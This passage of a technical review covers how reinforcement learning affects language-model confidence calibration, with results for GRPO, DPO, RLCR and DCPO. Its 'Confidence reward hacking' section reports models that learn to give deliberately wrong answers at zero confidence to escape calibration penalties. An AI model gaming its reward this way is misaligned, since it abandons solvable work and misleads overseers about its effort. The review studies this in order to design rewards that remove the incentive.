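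GRPO lowered ECE in all twelve combinations of model size and dataset, but it left confidence almost unchanged. When confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, accuracy plus ECE equals mean confidence. This sum was between 97.3% and 99.1% before training and between 97.7% and 100% after GRPO. The model made fewer errors but was about as sure of the remaining ones as before. On OpenBookQA, its ECE is close to that of SFT only because 94% of its answers are right.

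Yaldiz and colleagues then sampled the starting models 64 times per question. Depending on the model and dataset, 94.6% to 99.9% of responses had a final-token probability above 0.99, whether the answer was right or wrong. GRPO therefore had very few responses with lower confidence to reinforce.

Part of the difference in ECE between the SFT and GRPO models may come from the response format. The SFT models answer at once, while the GRPO models reason first, and reasoning by itself tends to raise the probability of the final token.

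Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B on identical data in three ways: SFT, GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. For classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, the model judged its own answer, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The averages over seven tasks were:

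| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, which is true relative to SFT. Relative to the starting model, ECE improved under both, and only DPO made the model somewhat worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones by confidence. The starting model's last training stage was also GRPO, so the experiment measures the effect of further training of this kind on a model that is already overconfident.

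Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE under GRPO to higher accuracy, but that can't explain the drop on every task. On trivia questions without reference documents, accuracy barely moved, from 54.2% to 54.4%, while ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 and AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.869. The improvement probably came from including the Yes/No self-judgments in the training data. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy says "Yes" whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Confidence should then jump from near zero to near one where accuracy passes 50%. Xie and colleagues observed such a jump on these questions after both GRPO and DPO. Training had put the jump in the right place, but confidence still didn't rise gradually with accuracy.

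Step-shaped confidence is awkward to use because moving a threshold may have little effect. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever confidence falls below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. With the SFT model, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the system searched.

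Models trained on human preferences show similar errors. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured the probabilities that several such models gave to the option letters in multiple-choice questions and found ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201. Further fine-tuning on questions and answers from the relevant domain reduced the ECEs to between 0.024 and 0.065. The information needed for calibrated probabilities was therefore either still in the models or easy to relearn.

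### Stated confidence

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement of stated confidence under correctness-only training. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones.

| Benchmarks | Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier loss | ECE |
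|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Before | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.332 | 0.344 |
| Mathematics | After | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.311 | 0.315 |
| General | Before | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.452 | 0.469 |
| General | After | 43.9% | 0.642 | 0.503 | 0.515 |

ECE fell on mathematics and rose on the general benchmarks. If stated confidence was too high throughout, which is likely with errors this large, mean confidence rose from about 94% to 96% on mathematics and from about 92% to 95% elsewhere. Confidence therefore rose by similar amounts on both, and ECE moved in opposite directions because accuracy improved on mathematics and slipped on the other tasks.

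Most of the overconfidence predates correctness-only training. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per training question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before that training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the right ones.

Preference training can push stated confidence up more directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA to compare models before and after such training. Before training, the models gave a fairly wide range of confidence scores from 0 to 10. Afterward, they mostly gave high scores. To find out why, the researchers tested the reward models on pairs of responses in which people had marked one as better, appending random confidence scores that were either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

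The reward model ArmoRM strongly favoured high confidence scores. When two copies of the same good response differed only in the appended score, it preferred the more confident copy 2,884 times and the less confident one 89 times. For copies of the same bad response, the counts were 2,598 and 374. Without scores, it preferred the good response to the bad one in 2,737 of 2,968 cases. When the good response had a low score and the bad one a high score, it preferred the bad one in 1,754 of 2,952 cases. A model trained with DPO, which can also act as a reward model, had a weaker form of the same bias, with counts of 1,780 and 1,205 for copies of the same good response.

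A bias in the reward model may not reach the policy, because ordinary training prompts rarely ask for confidence. Leng and colleagues report that standard training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm, made calibration worse. But in their table, which covers two models, two prompting styles and six datasets, ECE rose in 11 of 24 cases and fell in 13.

Their ablation is stronger evidence. They kept the biased reward model and added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. ECE was then higher than under standard PPO in 15 of the 24 cases, and in 9 of the 12 for Llama3-8B. When that model answered grade-school mathematics problems directly, it was right 10.5% of the time, with an ECE of 0.895 and an AUROC of 0.5, the values it would get by stating 10 out of 10 every time.

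Leng and colleagues propose two variants of PPO. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model first, so that a high score raises the reward of a preferred response and lowers that of a rejected one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s, rescaled to between 0 and 1, before scoring the response, and then adjusts the resulting reward r̂:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5),

where Δ is a running average of past rewards. High confidence pays when the response is better than average and costs when it is worse.

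Neither variant needs reference answers, because each uses human preference, or a prediction of it, as a stand-in for correctness. However, people can prefer a wrong response. PPO-C's adjustment is also not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in s, so the best report is 1 if the expected reward exceeds Δ and 0 if it falls short, never a value in between.

Both variants reduced ECE. For Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA directly, ECE was 0.173 under PPO, 0.121 under PPO-M and 0.046 under PPO-C, with about the same accuracy. AUROC was 0.58, 0.56 and 0.58 respectively, so the model's stated confidence moved closer to its average accuracy but did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

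High stated confidence also appears in more recent commercial models. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) gives an ECE of 0.33 for GPT-5-mini and 0.27 for GPT-5-nano on a dataset about humour in news headlines, and 0.62 and 0.45 respectively on ratings of emotional dominance in text. These measurements cover only the released models, so they can't show which training stage caused the error.

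### The answer distribution

Nakkiran and colleagues drew fifty responses per question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of responses that gave the most common answer with how often that answer was right. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models (those with pretraining only) were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

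In one comparison across training stages, Mistral-7B was well calibrated after pretraining and fairly well calibrated after SFT, but significantly miscalibrated after DPO. The damage here occurred at the preference stage, whereas in the 2023 study of alignment it occurred at instruction tuning.

The direct evidence on correctness-only training is more about how it narrows a model's outputs than how it affects calibration. D'Aliberti and colleagues measured a loss of variety among correct solutions, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes policies that end up with much of their probability on single outputs.

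Narrowing the answer distribution can improve calibration. When base models reasoned step by step through GSM8K's grade-school math problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples. The distribution was therefore underconfident, and concentrating it somewhat would have improved calibration. Post-trained models that reasoned were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder competition-style problems. A training method that sharpens every distribution by the same amount would improve calibration on GSM8K but worsen it on the harder problems.

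### Competing explanations

One explanation is that a reward for correctness favours putting all probability on the likeliest answer. This would narrow the answer distribution and make Yes/No judgments switch abruptly at 50%. It would not push stated confidence in either direction, because stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. The results of Xie and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues fit this explanation fairly well, but it doesn't account for the small rise in stated confidence.

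Preference training has a similar problem even when it fits human preferences exactly. DPO minimizes

−ln σ(β ln[ρ(w)/ρ(l)]),

where w is the preferred response, l the other one, ρ a response's probability divided by its probability under the starting model, and σ the logistic function. Suppose 70% of people prefer w. The loss is lowest when the σ term equals 0.7, which requires ρ(w)/ρ(l) = (7/3)^(1/β). At β = 0.1 this ratio is about 4,800. If the two responses started out equally likely, w ends up with 99.98% of their combined probability. Xiao and colleagues call such an excess *preference collapse*, and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model settles on one letter whether or not it is correct.

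Biased reward models should inflate stated confidence when training responses contain it, and the ablation by Leng and colleagues supports this. Correctness-only training uses no such model, so biased reward models can't directly cause the changes that occur during it. But they may have contributed to the high confidence that post-trained models already state when this training begins.

The training data may matter as well. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* found more harm from synthetic instruction data with a skewed distribution. Likelihood training fits whatever frequencies its data contain. SFT greatly improved calibration in the two Qwen3 comparisons because Yaldiz and colleagues and Xie and colleagues used labels from the same kinds of questions they tested. Instruction data written for other purposes doesn't match the test questions in this way. Narrow data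 should also do more damage on unfamiliar tasks, as Wang and colleagues found when they trained on mathematics and tested on general questions. Yaldiz and colleagues saw no such damage from GRPO, but their new datasets closely resembled the ones they trained on.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests that the conversational format contributes to overconfidence. Instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own earlier output than in the same answer presented as a user's. If this effect accounts for much of the overconfidence, presenting the model's answer as a user's should reduce it without retraining.

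Xiao and colleagues also blame poor calibration on too much fine-tuning. They define a critical accuracy, the highest that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Below it, in the "calibratable" regime, fine-tuning can improve calibration without lowering accuracy. Above it, they argue, some calibration error is unavoidable, and they add a penalty that pulls the confidence in each bin towards that bin's measured accuracy. Their practical warning about overfitting is reasonable, but the theoretical limit is doubtful. Any model that does better than chance can reach an ECE of zero on its top answers, without changing any of them, by giving each a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy.

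### Where calibration survives

Calibration is most reliable in base models that answer without reasoning first, and Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose that when a model gives its most common answer a probability of 70%, that answer is correct only 60% of the time. Lowering the answer's probability on all such questions would reduce the pretraining loss. They prove that a model's top answers are perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers the loss. They also conjecture that pretraining makes these adjustments when they are easy to learn. For an adjustment to be easy to learn, the model must be able to predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes anything.

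In one test, small add-on modules were trained to predict the answer distributions of Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K from the question alone. The models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated. Reasoning removes this predictability, because on a hard problem the model usually can't predict its answer until it has worked through the steps. This explains how a base model, even without reinforcement learning, can be calibrated when it answers a mathematics question directly and miscalibrated when it reasons about the same question.

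Even when training harms calibration, a model's confidence often ranks right answers above wrong ones about as well as before. AUROC, which measures this ranking, barely changed under GRPO in the experiment by Xie and colleagues and rose slightly on the mathematics benchmarks of Wang and colleagues. An operator with labelled examples can then correct the confidence values. For GPT-5-mini on the humour dataset, fitting a simple curve from stated confidence to accuracy reduced ECE from 0.33 to 0.03. But the Brier loss fell only from 0.337 to 0.235, slightly below the 0.25 that reporting 50% every time would score. The correction removed nearly all of the measured overconfidence, but the corrected confidence still gave little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

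## Scoring the confidence a response states

Correctness-only training ignores the confidence a response states, and the simplest remedy is to include it in the reward. The response ends with a stated confidence c. With z = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Damani and colleagues use the reward

r = z − (c − z)²,

which is correctness minus the Brier loss of the stated confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), and most later work on stated confidence builds on it or compares itself with it.

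### What the reward favours

If an answer is correct with probability p, the expected Brier loss of a stated confidence c is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². Subtracting this from the expected correctness p gives

E[r] = p² − (c − p)².

For any p, the expected reward is highest when c = p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the best response gives the answer most likely to be correct and states the true probability that it is correct.

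RLCR still rewards each sample separately, so some deterministic policy is optimal. In the 70/30 class, a policy that always answers A with 70% confidence gets an average reward of 0.7² = 0.49. A policy that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, stating 70% confidence in A and 30% in B, averages 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.37. The best policy's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it never answers B.

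With only two possible answers, RLCR favours A over B exactly as strongly as correctness-only training does, because 0.49 − 0.09 and 0.7 − 0.3 both equal 0.40. With more candidates, RLCR favours the more likely answer less strongly than correctness-only training does. For example, two answers that are correct 30% and 20% of the time differ by 0.10 in expected correctness but only by 0.05 in p².

The reward also separates correct answers from wrong ones less when the stated confidence is low. At confidence c, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c², a difference of 2c. This difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.1 at 5%. A model that honestly states low confidence on hard questions therefore gets a weak signal for solving them.

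### Confidence reward hacking

Other calibration penalties can reward deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the reward is correctness minus the logarithmic loss. An honest answer with p = 0.2 earns an average of 0.2 for correctness and loses 0.50 to the penalty, for a total of −0.30. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero incurs almost no penalty and earns about 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

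| Reward | Expected reward of an honest answer with p = 0.2 | An honest answer beats a deliberately wrong one if |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness − Brier loss (RLCR) | 0.04 | p > 0 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier loss | −0.12 | p > 0.50 |
| Correctness − logarithmic loss | −0.30 | p > 0.65 |
| − Brier loss alone | −0.16 | never |

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid the problem. They write f(c) for the reward for a correct answer and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one, so the expected reward is p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c). Two requirements apply.

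- Honesty must pay. The expected reward must peak at c = p for every p, so its slope there must be zero: p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. In addition, f must not fall with c and g must not rise.
- Effort must pay. The expected reward of an honest answer must not fall as p rises. Given the first requirement, its slope is simply f(p) − g(p), so a correct answer must never earn less than a wrong one with the same confidence.

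As c rises, f can only rise and g can only fall, so the gap between them is smallest near c = 0 and only needs checking there. If the Brier loss has weight k, the gap near zero is 1 − k, so the scheme is safe only for k ≤ 1. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest safe weight. With k = ½, the expected reward is ½p + ½p², and correctness keeps at least half its usual value even on questions the model will almost certainly get wrong.

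For the logarithmic loss with weight k, the gap is 1 + k ln(c/(1 − c)), which falls without limit as c approaches zero, so no positive weight is safe unless the allowed confidence has a lower bound above zero. With k = 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, the scheme is safe for confidence above 1/203. Damani and colleagues reached the same conclusion for rewards that add a constant bonus for correctness. They found that a bounded scoring rule works if the bonus is large enough, but an unbounded one may not.

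Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards. One of their datasets was a version of HotpotQA that removes two source paragraphs at random, so that some questions lack the evidence needed to answer them. They report accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | HotpotQA variant: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: easy | DeepMath: hard | BigMath: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
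| Correctness − Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness − log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

On the HotpotQA variant, doubling the Brier weight cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up on questions it is unlikely to get right. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with confidence 0. On the DeepMath problems, both hackable rewards made accuracy collapse completely. With the Brier or logarithmic loss alone, accuracy was close to zero on every dataset.

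However, models do not always respond to this incentive. On the hard BigMath problems, the model was right about a third of the time, well below the 50% at which an honest attempt starts to earn more expected reward than a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence under the doubled Brier loss. Yet its accuracy hardly changed. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines when hacking occurs.

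A reward scheme that gives no incentive to hack can still train poorly. One of the provably safe schemes gives a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. On easy DeepMath problems it reached only 33% accuracy, compared with 53% for correctness-only training, possibly because the gap between its rewards for correct and wrong answers, −ln(1 − c), is only about half of RLCR's when confidence is low.

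Damani and colleagues had earlier produced reward hacking in an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also choose an explicitly invalid answer. Under the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give the invalid answer with confidence 0 almost every time, so its accuracy was zero and its ECE was perfect. Under the Brier penalty, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02.

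They saw no such collapse on HotpotQA, where the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and RLCR 62.1%. But they trained on questions with some of the evidence removed and tested on questions that kept all of it. That test could miss a collapse that occurs only when evidence is lacking, where the incentive to hack the reward is strongest.

### The same rewards from a choice to abstain

One can also derive the non-hackable rewards from decisions about when to answer. In the abstention scheme from the opening section, a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. If the penalty for an error is t/(1 − t), a model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its probability of being correct exceeds t. *Behavioural calibration* means that a model follows this rule for any t a user might choose.

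Training with one fixed confidence threshold is simple and gives useful control over when a model answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But the model learns only whether its confidence is above or below that threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that if errors become more or less harmful, this generally requires retraining or another model.

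Damani and colleagues trained a baseline model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. When they told the trained model not to abstain and asked for its confidence instead, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, slightly better than the 0.37 from correctness-only training but far worse than RLCR's 0.03.

An alternative is to put the threshold in the prompt and vary it during training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen3-4B in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. The model's abstention rate barely changed with the threshold, and it abstained too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that models trained for one penalty each did better than a single model that received the penalty in its prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026)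 cites work in which an instruction to abstain changed abstention more than the size of the penalty did. It also cites an experiment in which training with abstention as an option ended with the model always abstaining.

Wu and colleagues solved the problem by having the model state a confidence c and leaving the decision to a fixed rule, which accepts the answer if c is at least t. The reward can then cover all thresholds at once. For a given t, multiplying all three payoffs by 2(1 − t) does not change which choice is best. It turns them into 2(1 − t) for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −2t for an error. Averaging over thresholds between 0 and 1, where only those up to c lead to an answer, gives

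- for a correct answer, ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²;
- for a wrong answer, −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

These are exactly RLCR's rewards, so training on them is equivalent to training a model to abstain well at every threshold, with the thresholds weighted this way.

Wu and colleagues also tried a weighting that emphasizes thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a logarithmic reward with clipped confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that every scheme meeting their conditions, in the weak form that allows ties, is a weighted average over abstention thresholds plus a constant for correct answers and a constant for wrong ones. The constant for correct answers must be at least as large as the one for wrong answers. Correctness-only training is the special case in which every threshold has zero weight, leaving only the constants.

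The weighting matters in practice because it determines which errors are penalized most. RLCR penalizes a confidence 20 points too high as much as one 20 points too low. Tan and colleagues built schemes that penalize one direction more than the other, and the trained models mostly leaned towards the error with the smaller penalty. An operator worried about overconfidence could use such a scheme to penalize it more heavily, although a model that followed the incentives perfectly would report p under all the strictly proper versions.

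Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on AIME competition problems and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder ones. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that does not depend on bin edges:

| Test | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Smoothed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Correctness only | 70.5% | 0.877 | 0.223 |
| AIME 2024 | Correctness − Brier | 75.5% | 0.955 | 0.032 |
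| BeyondAIME | Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 |
| BeyondAIME | Correctness − Brier | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 |

Both calibration and ranking improved without a loss of accuracy, but the transfer to factual questions was weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On SimpleQA, training reduced the smoothed ECE from 0.821 to 0.459, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451. However, the trained model was right only 5.8% of the time, so it must have stated an average confidence of roughly 50%, when a calibrated model with the same accuracy would have stated about 6%. The rise in AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704 is better evidence that some of the benefit transferred.

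PPO also trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward a response will receive, with squared error as the loss. When the reward is correctness, the critic's output therefore estimates the probability that the response is correct. On the mathematics benchmark BeyondAIME, the critic had a smoothed ECE of 0.061, well below that of the stated confidence, but on SimpleQA its error was 0.665.

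Wu and colleagues extended the reward to individual steps of a solution, even though they had labels only for final answers. The model stated a confidence for each step, and training scored either the product of these numbers or the lowest one. The product can look calibrated when the individual numbers are too high, because ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%. When the lowest number is scored instead, the model must give at least one step 11% to reach the same overall confidence. In a test with GPT-5 judging the steps, training on the lowest number separated correct steps from wrong ones better than training on the product (AUROC 0.788 against 0.741).

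### RLCR in and out of domain

In Damani and colleagues' main experiments, each response has four parts: reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 32 responses per prompt, no KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. One run used 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of these had both relevant paragraphs removed, and another third had one removed. Another run used 15,000 mathematics problems. The correctness-only models never had to state a confidence in training, so the researchers obtained one at test time by adding a sentence for the model to complete.

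| Training data and method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier loss | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: same, plus separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
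| Maths: same, plus separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The classifier is a second language model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first one's answers are correct. RLCR uses only one model, and it matched or beat the classifier on HotpotQA. On mathematics the classifier was better at ranking answers, but its calibration transferred less well to other tasks.

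RLCR's ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA makes its stated confidence look better than it is. A model that gave 62% confidence for every answer would have a Brier loss of 0.235, and RLCR's was 0.21. Most of the improvement over correctness-only training therefore comes from lowering average confidence to the right level, and a smaller part from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's ECE is still large, at 0.21.

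The reward contributed more to calibration than the written analysis did. Without the analysis at test time, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Preceding RLCR with a short round of supervised training on uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 improved AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78. But accuracy on the other tasks fell to 43.8%, and the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

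Calibrating single responses should also make their confidences consistent with one another, since calibrated confidences in mutually exclusive answers can't add up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses per question and added up the mean confidence in each distinct answer. For RLCR on HotpotQA, the sums clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1, but by less than for the model rewarded only for correctness. Contradictions like the one in the opening example, with 90% for A and 80% for B, therefore became less common even though the reward doesn't compare responses. But the reward doesn't train the model to give A and B at frequencies that match these confidences.

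### When the stated confidence hardly moves

The gains depend on the starting model. For Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for correctness-only training, and raised AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.58. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) had less success with the larger Qwen3-14B. After 437 steps with an RLCR-style reward, mean stated confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The runs were only lightly tuned, so this failure doesn't show that the method can't work on this model.

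Wang and colleagues explain why confidence can get stuck. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model actually writes, and before training the models they tested mostly wrote a few high ones. Let π_i be the probability of stating the value c_i, u_i its expected reward and J the average reward over all values. The push on the log-weight of c_i is then

π_i (u_i − J),

which is small when π_i is small, however good the value would be. Suppose a model solves a question half the time and states 95% in 99 of 100 responses and 50% in the remaining one. The push towards "50%" is about 0.002. If it stated the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.05, or 25 times as large.

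When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model shifted probability among a few dominant confidence values, which brought its average confidence closer to its average accuracy. Its confidence responded only weakly to difficulty. Pass@1 dropped by 39.1% between two mathematics benchmarks, while mean stated confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

CalibSFT trains the model to state a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. It samples 50 responses per question and replaces the confidence in each with a target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's score, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question half the time, correct responses get 75% and wrong ones 25%. The training set contains equally many responses for each target value, since otherwise 61% of targets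 would be exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns confidence from all responses but reasoning only from correct ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate errors. Starting reinforcement learning from this model improved calibration and ranking under five methods, with similar accuracy.

Wang and colleagues prove that the mixed target averages to the true success rate on each question. It is therefore the right target for confidence based on the question alone, but not for confidence that also uses the reasoning. In the opening section's example, the model is right 70% of the time, but responses that include a sound check are right 95% of the time. For those responses, the mixed target averages 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 95% = 82.5%, which is too low. Later reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule can correct this, so the target does less harm as a starting point than as the final objective.

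### Does calibration conflict with accuracy?

In theory, RLCR should not reduce accuracy, but in practice the loss has varied. Damani and colleagues measured a drop of about one percentage point on HotpotQA, and Tan and colleagues measured a drop of one or two points, or none, on most datasets. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, accuracy was 56.5% with RLCR and 60.4% with plain GRPO.

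Ma and colleagues attribute such losses to a conflict between gradients. For one prompt, let P be the policy's success rate and C its mean confidence. They compare the direction that raises P fastest with the direction that lowers a calibration loss ℓ(C, P) fastest, using the geometry of the natural gradient. The inner product of the two directions, which is negative when they oppose each other, comes out as

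−(∂ℓ/∂C) · Cov(correctness, confidence).

The result needs two stated assumptions. The model must be overconfident on the prompt, so that lowering C reduces the loss, and its correct responses must have higher confidence on average than its wrong ones. Under these assumptions, an update that makes correct responses more frequent also raises mean confidence, which was already too high.

There is a third assumption in the proof, and it matters more. The calculation holds P fixed inside the loss, although the update is meant to raise P. Take the squared gap (C − P)² as the loss, and let Δ be the difference in mean confidence between correct and wrong responses. With the missing term included, the inner product becomes

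2(C − P) · P(1 − P) · (1 − Δ).

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so Δ is below 1 for any overconfident model, and the inner product is positive. Suppose a model is right half the time and states an average confidence of 92% when right and 88% when wrong. An update that raises accuracy by one percentage point raises mean confidence by only 0.04 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows. For this loss, the conflict exists only if training treats the current accuracy as a fixed target.

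Credit assignment is a more plausible explanation for the measured losses. RLCR applies one reward to the whole response, so the reward for the reasoning also depends on the confidence stated after it. A correct solution receives 0.99 if it ends with "90%" but 0.19 if it ends with "10%". With few samples, this adds noise to the signal about which reasoning works.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

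The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose addresses credit assignment directly. In *decoupled calibration policy optimization* (DCPO), a marker separates the reasoning and answer from the confidence. The tokens before the marker receive an advantage based only on correctness. The confidence tokens receive their own advantage, based on the reward

−|c − (½ · group accuracy + ½ · z)|,

where group accuracy is the share of correct answers among the eight responses sampled for the prompt. Each kind of advantage is normalized separately within the group. Since the answer tokens never receive a calibration reward, a deliberately wrong answer can't profit from one, which removes the direct incentive for confidence reward hacking.

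The group's accuracy is a less noisy target than a single outcome. For a question with success rate p, a single outcome has variance p(1 − p), and the average of eight outcomes has an eighth of that. GRPO already samples the group, so the estimate requires no extra sampling.

Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
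| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO improves on RLCR mainly in accuracy, since their calibration errors are close. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v5, DCPO was also more accurate, at 31.4% compared with 26.7% for RLCR, and the ECEs were again close, at 0.223 and 0.231. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation but kept DCPO's other components, accuracy on mathematics fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

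Damani and colleagues' results are less favourable to separation. They took a model already trained for correctness and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. The model kept its accuracy of 62.0%, but its ECE was 0.08 and its AUROC 0.53 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.03 and 0.69 for RLCR. Timing may explain the difference from DCPO, which trains reasoning and confidence together, whereas this model learned its confidence after its reasoning. The separation is also incomplete in both cases. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) notes that in DCPO both signals still update the same parameters.

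Combining group accuracy with individual correctness in the target was important. With group accuracy alone, ECE rose to 0.209, and with individual correctness alone, accuracy fell to 58.7%. The model trained on group accuracy was well calibrated on the easier MATH-500 problems, with an ECE of 0.038, but had an ECE of 0.433 on AIME 2025. It had apparently not learned to lower its confidence on problems much harder than most of its training problems.

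DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target. Suppose the model solves a question 70% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is then about 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. Stating 70% gives an expected distance of 0.21, while stating 85% gives 0.15, so the reward favours overstatement. On a question the model solves 30% of the time, the best report is 15%. Squared distance to the same target would make 70% the best report on the first question. Ma and colleagues prove that decoupled training leads to calibrated confidence under a strictly proper rule, but this proof does not cover the reward they used.

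Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep a single reward for the whole response and ask the model for a second number, its confidence that the reasoning is sound. They subtract a further penalty from RLCR's reward. This penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the two confidences when the answer is correct, and to the square of the confidence in the reasoning when it is wrong.

| Model and method | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
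|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
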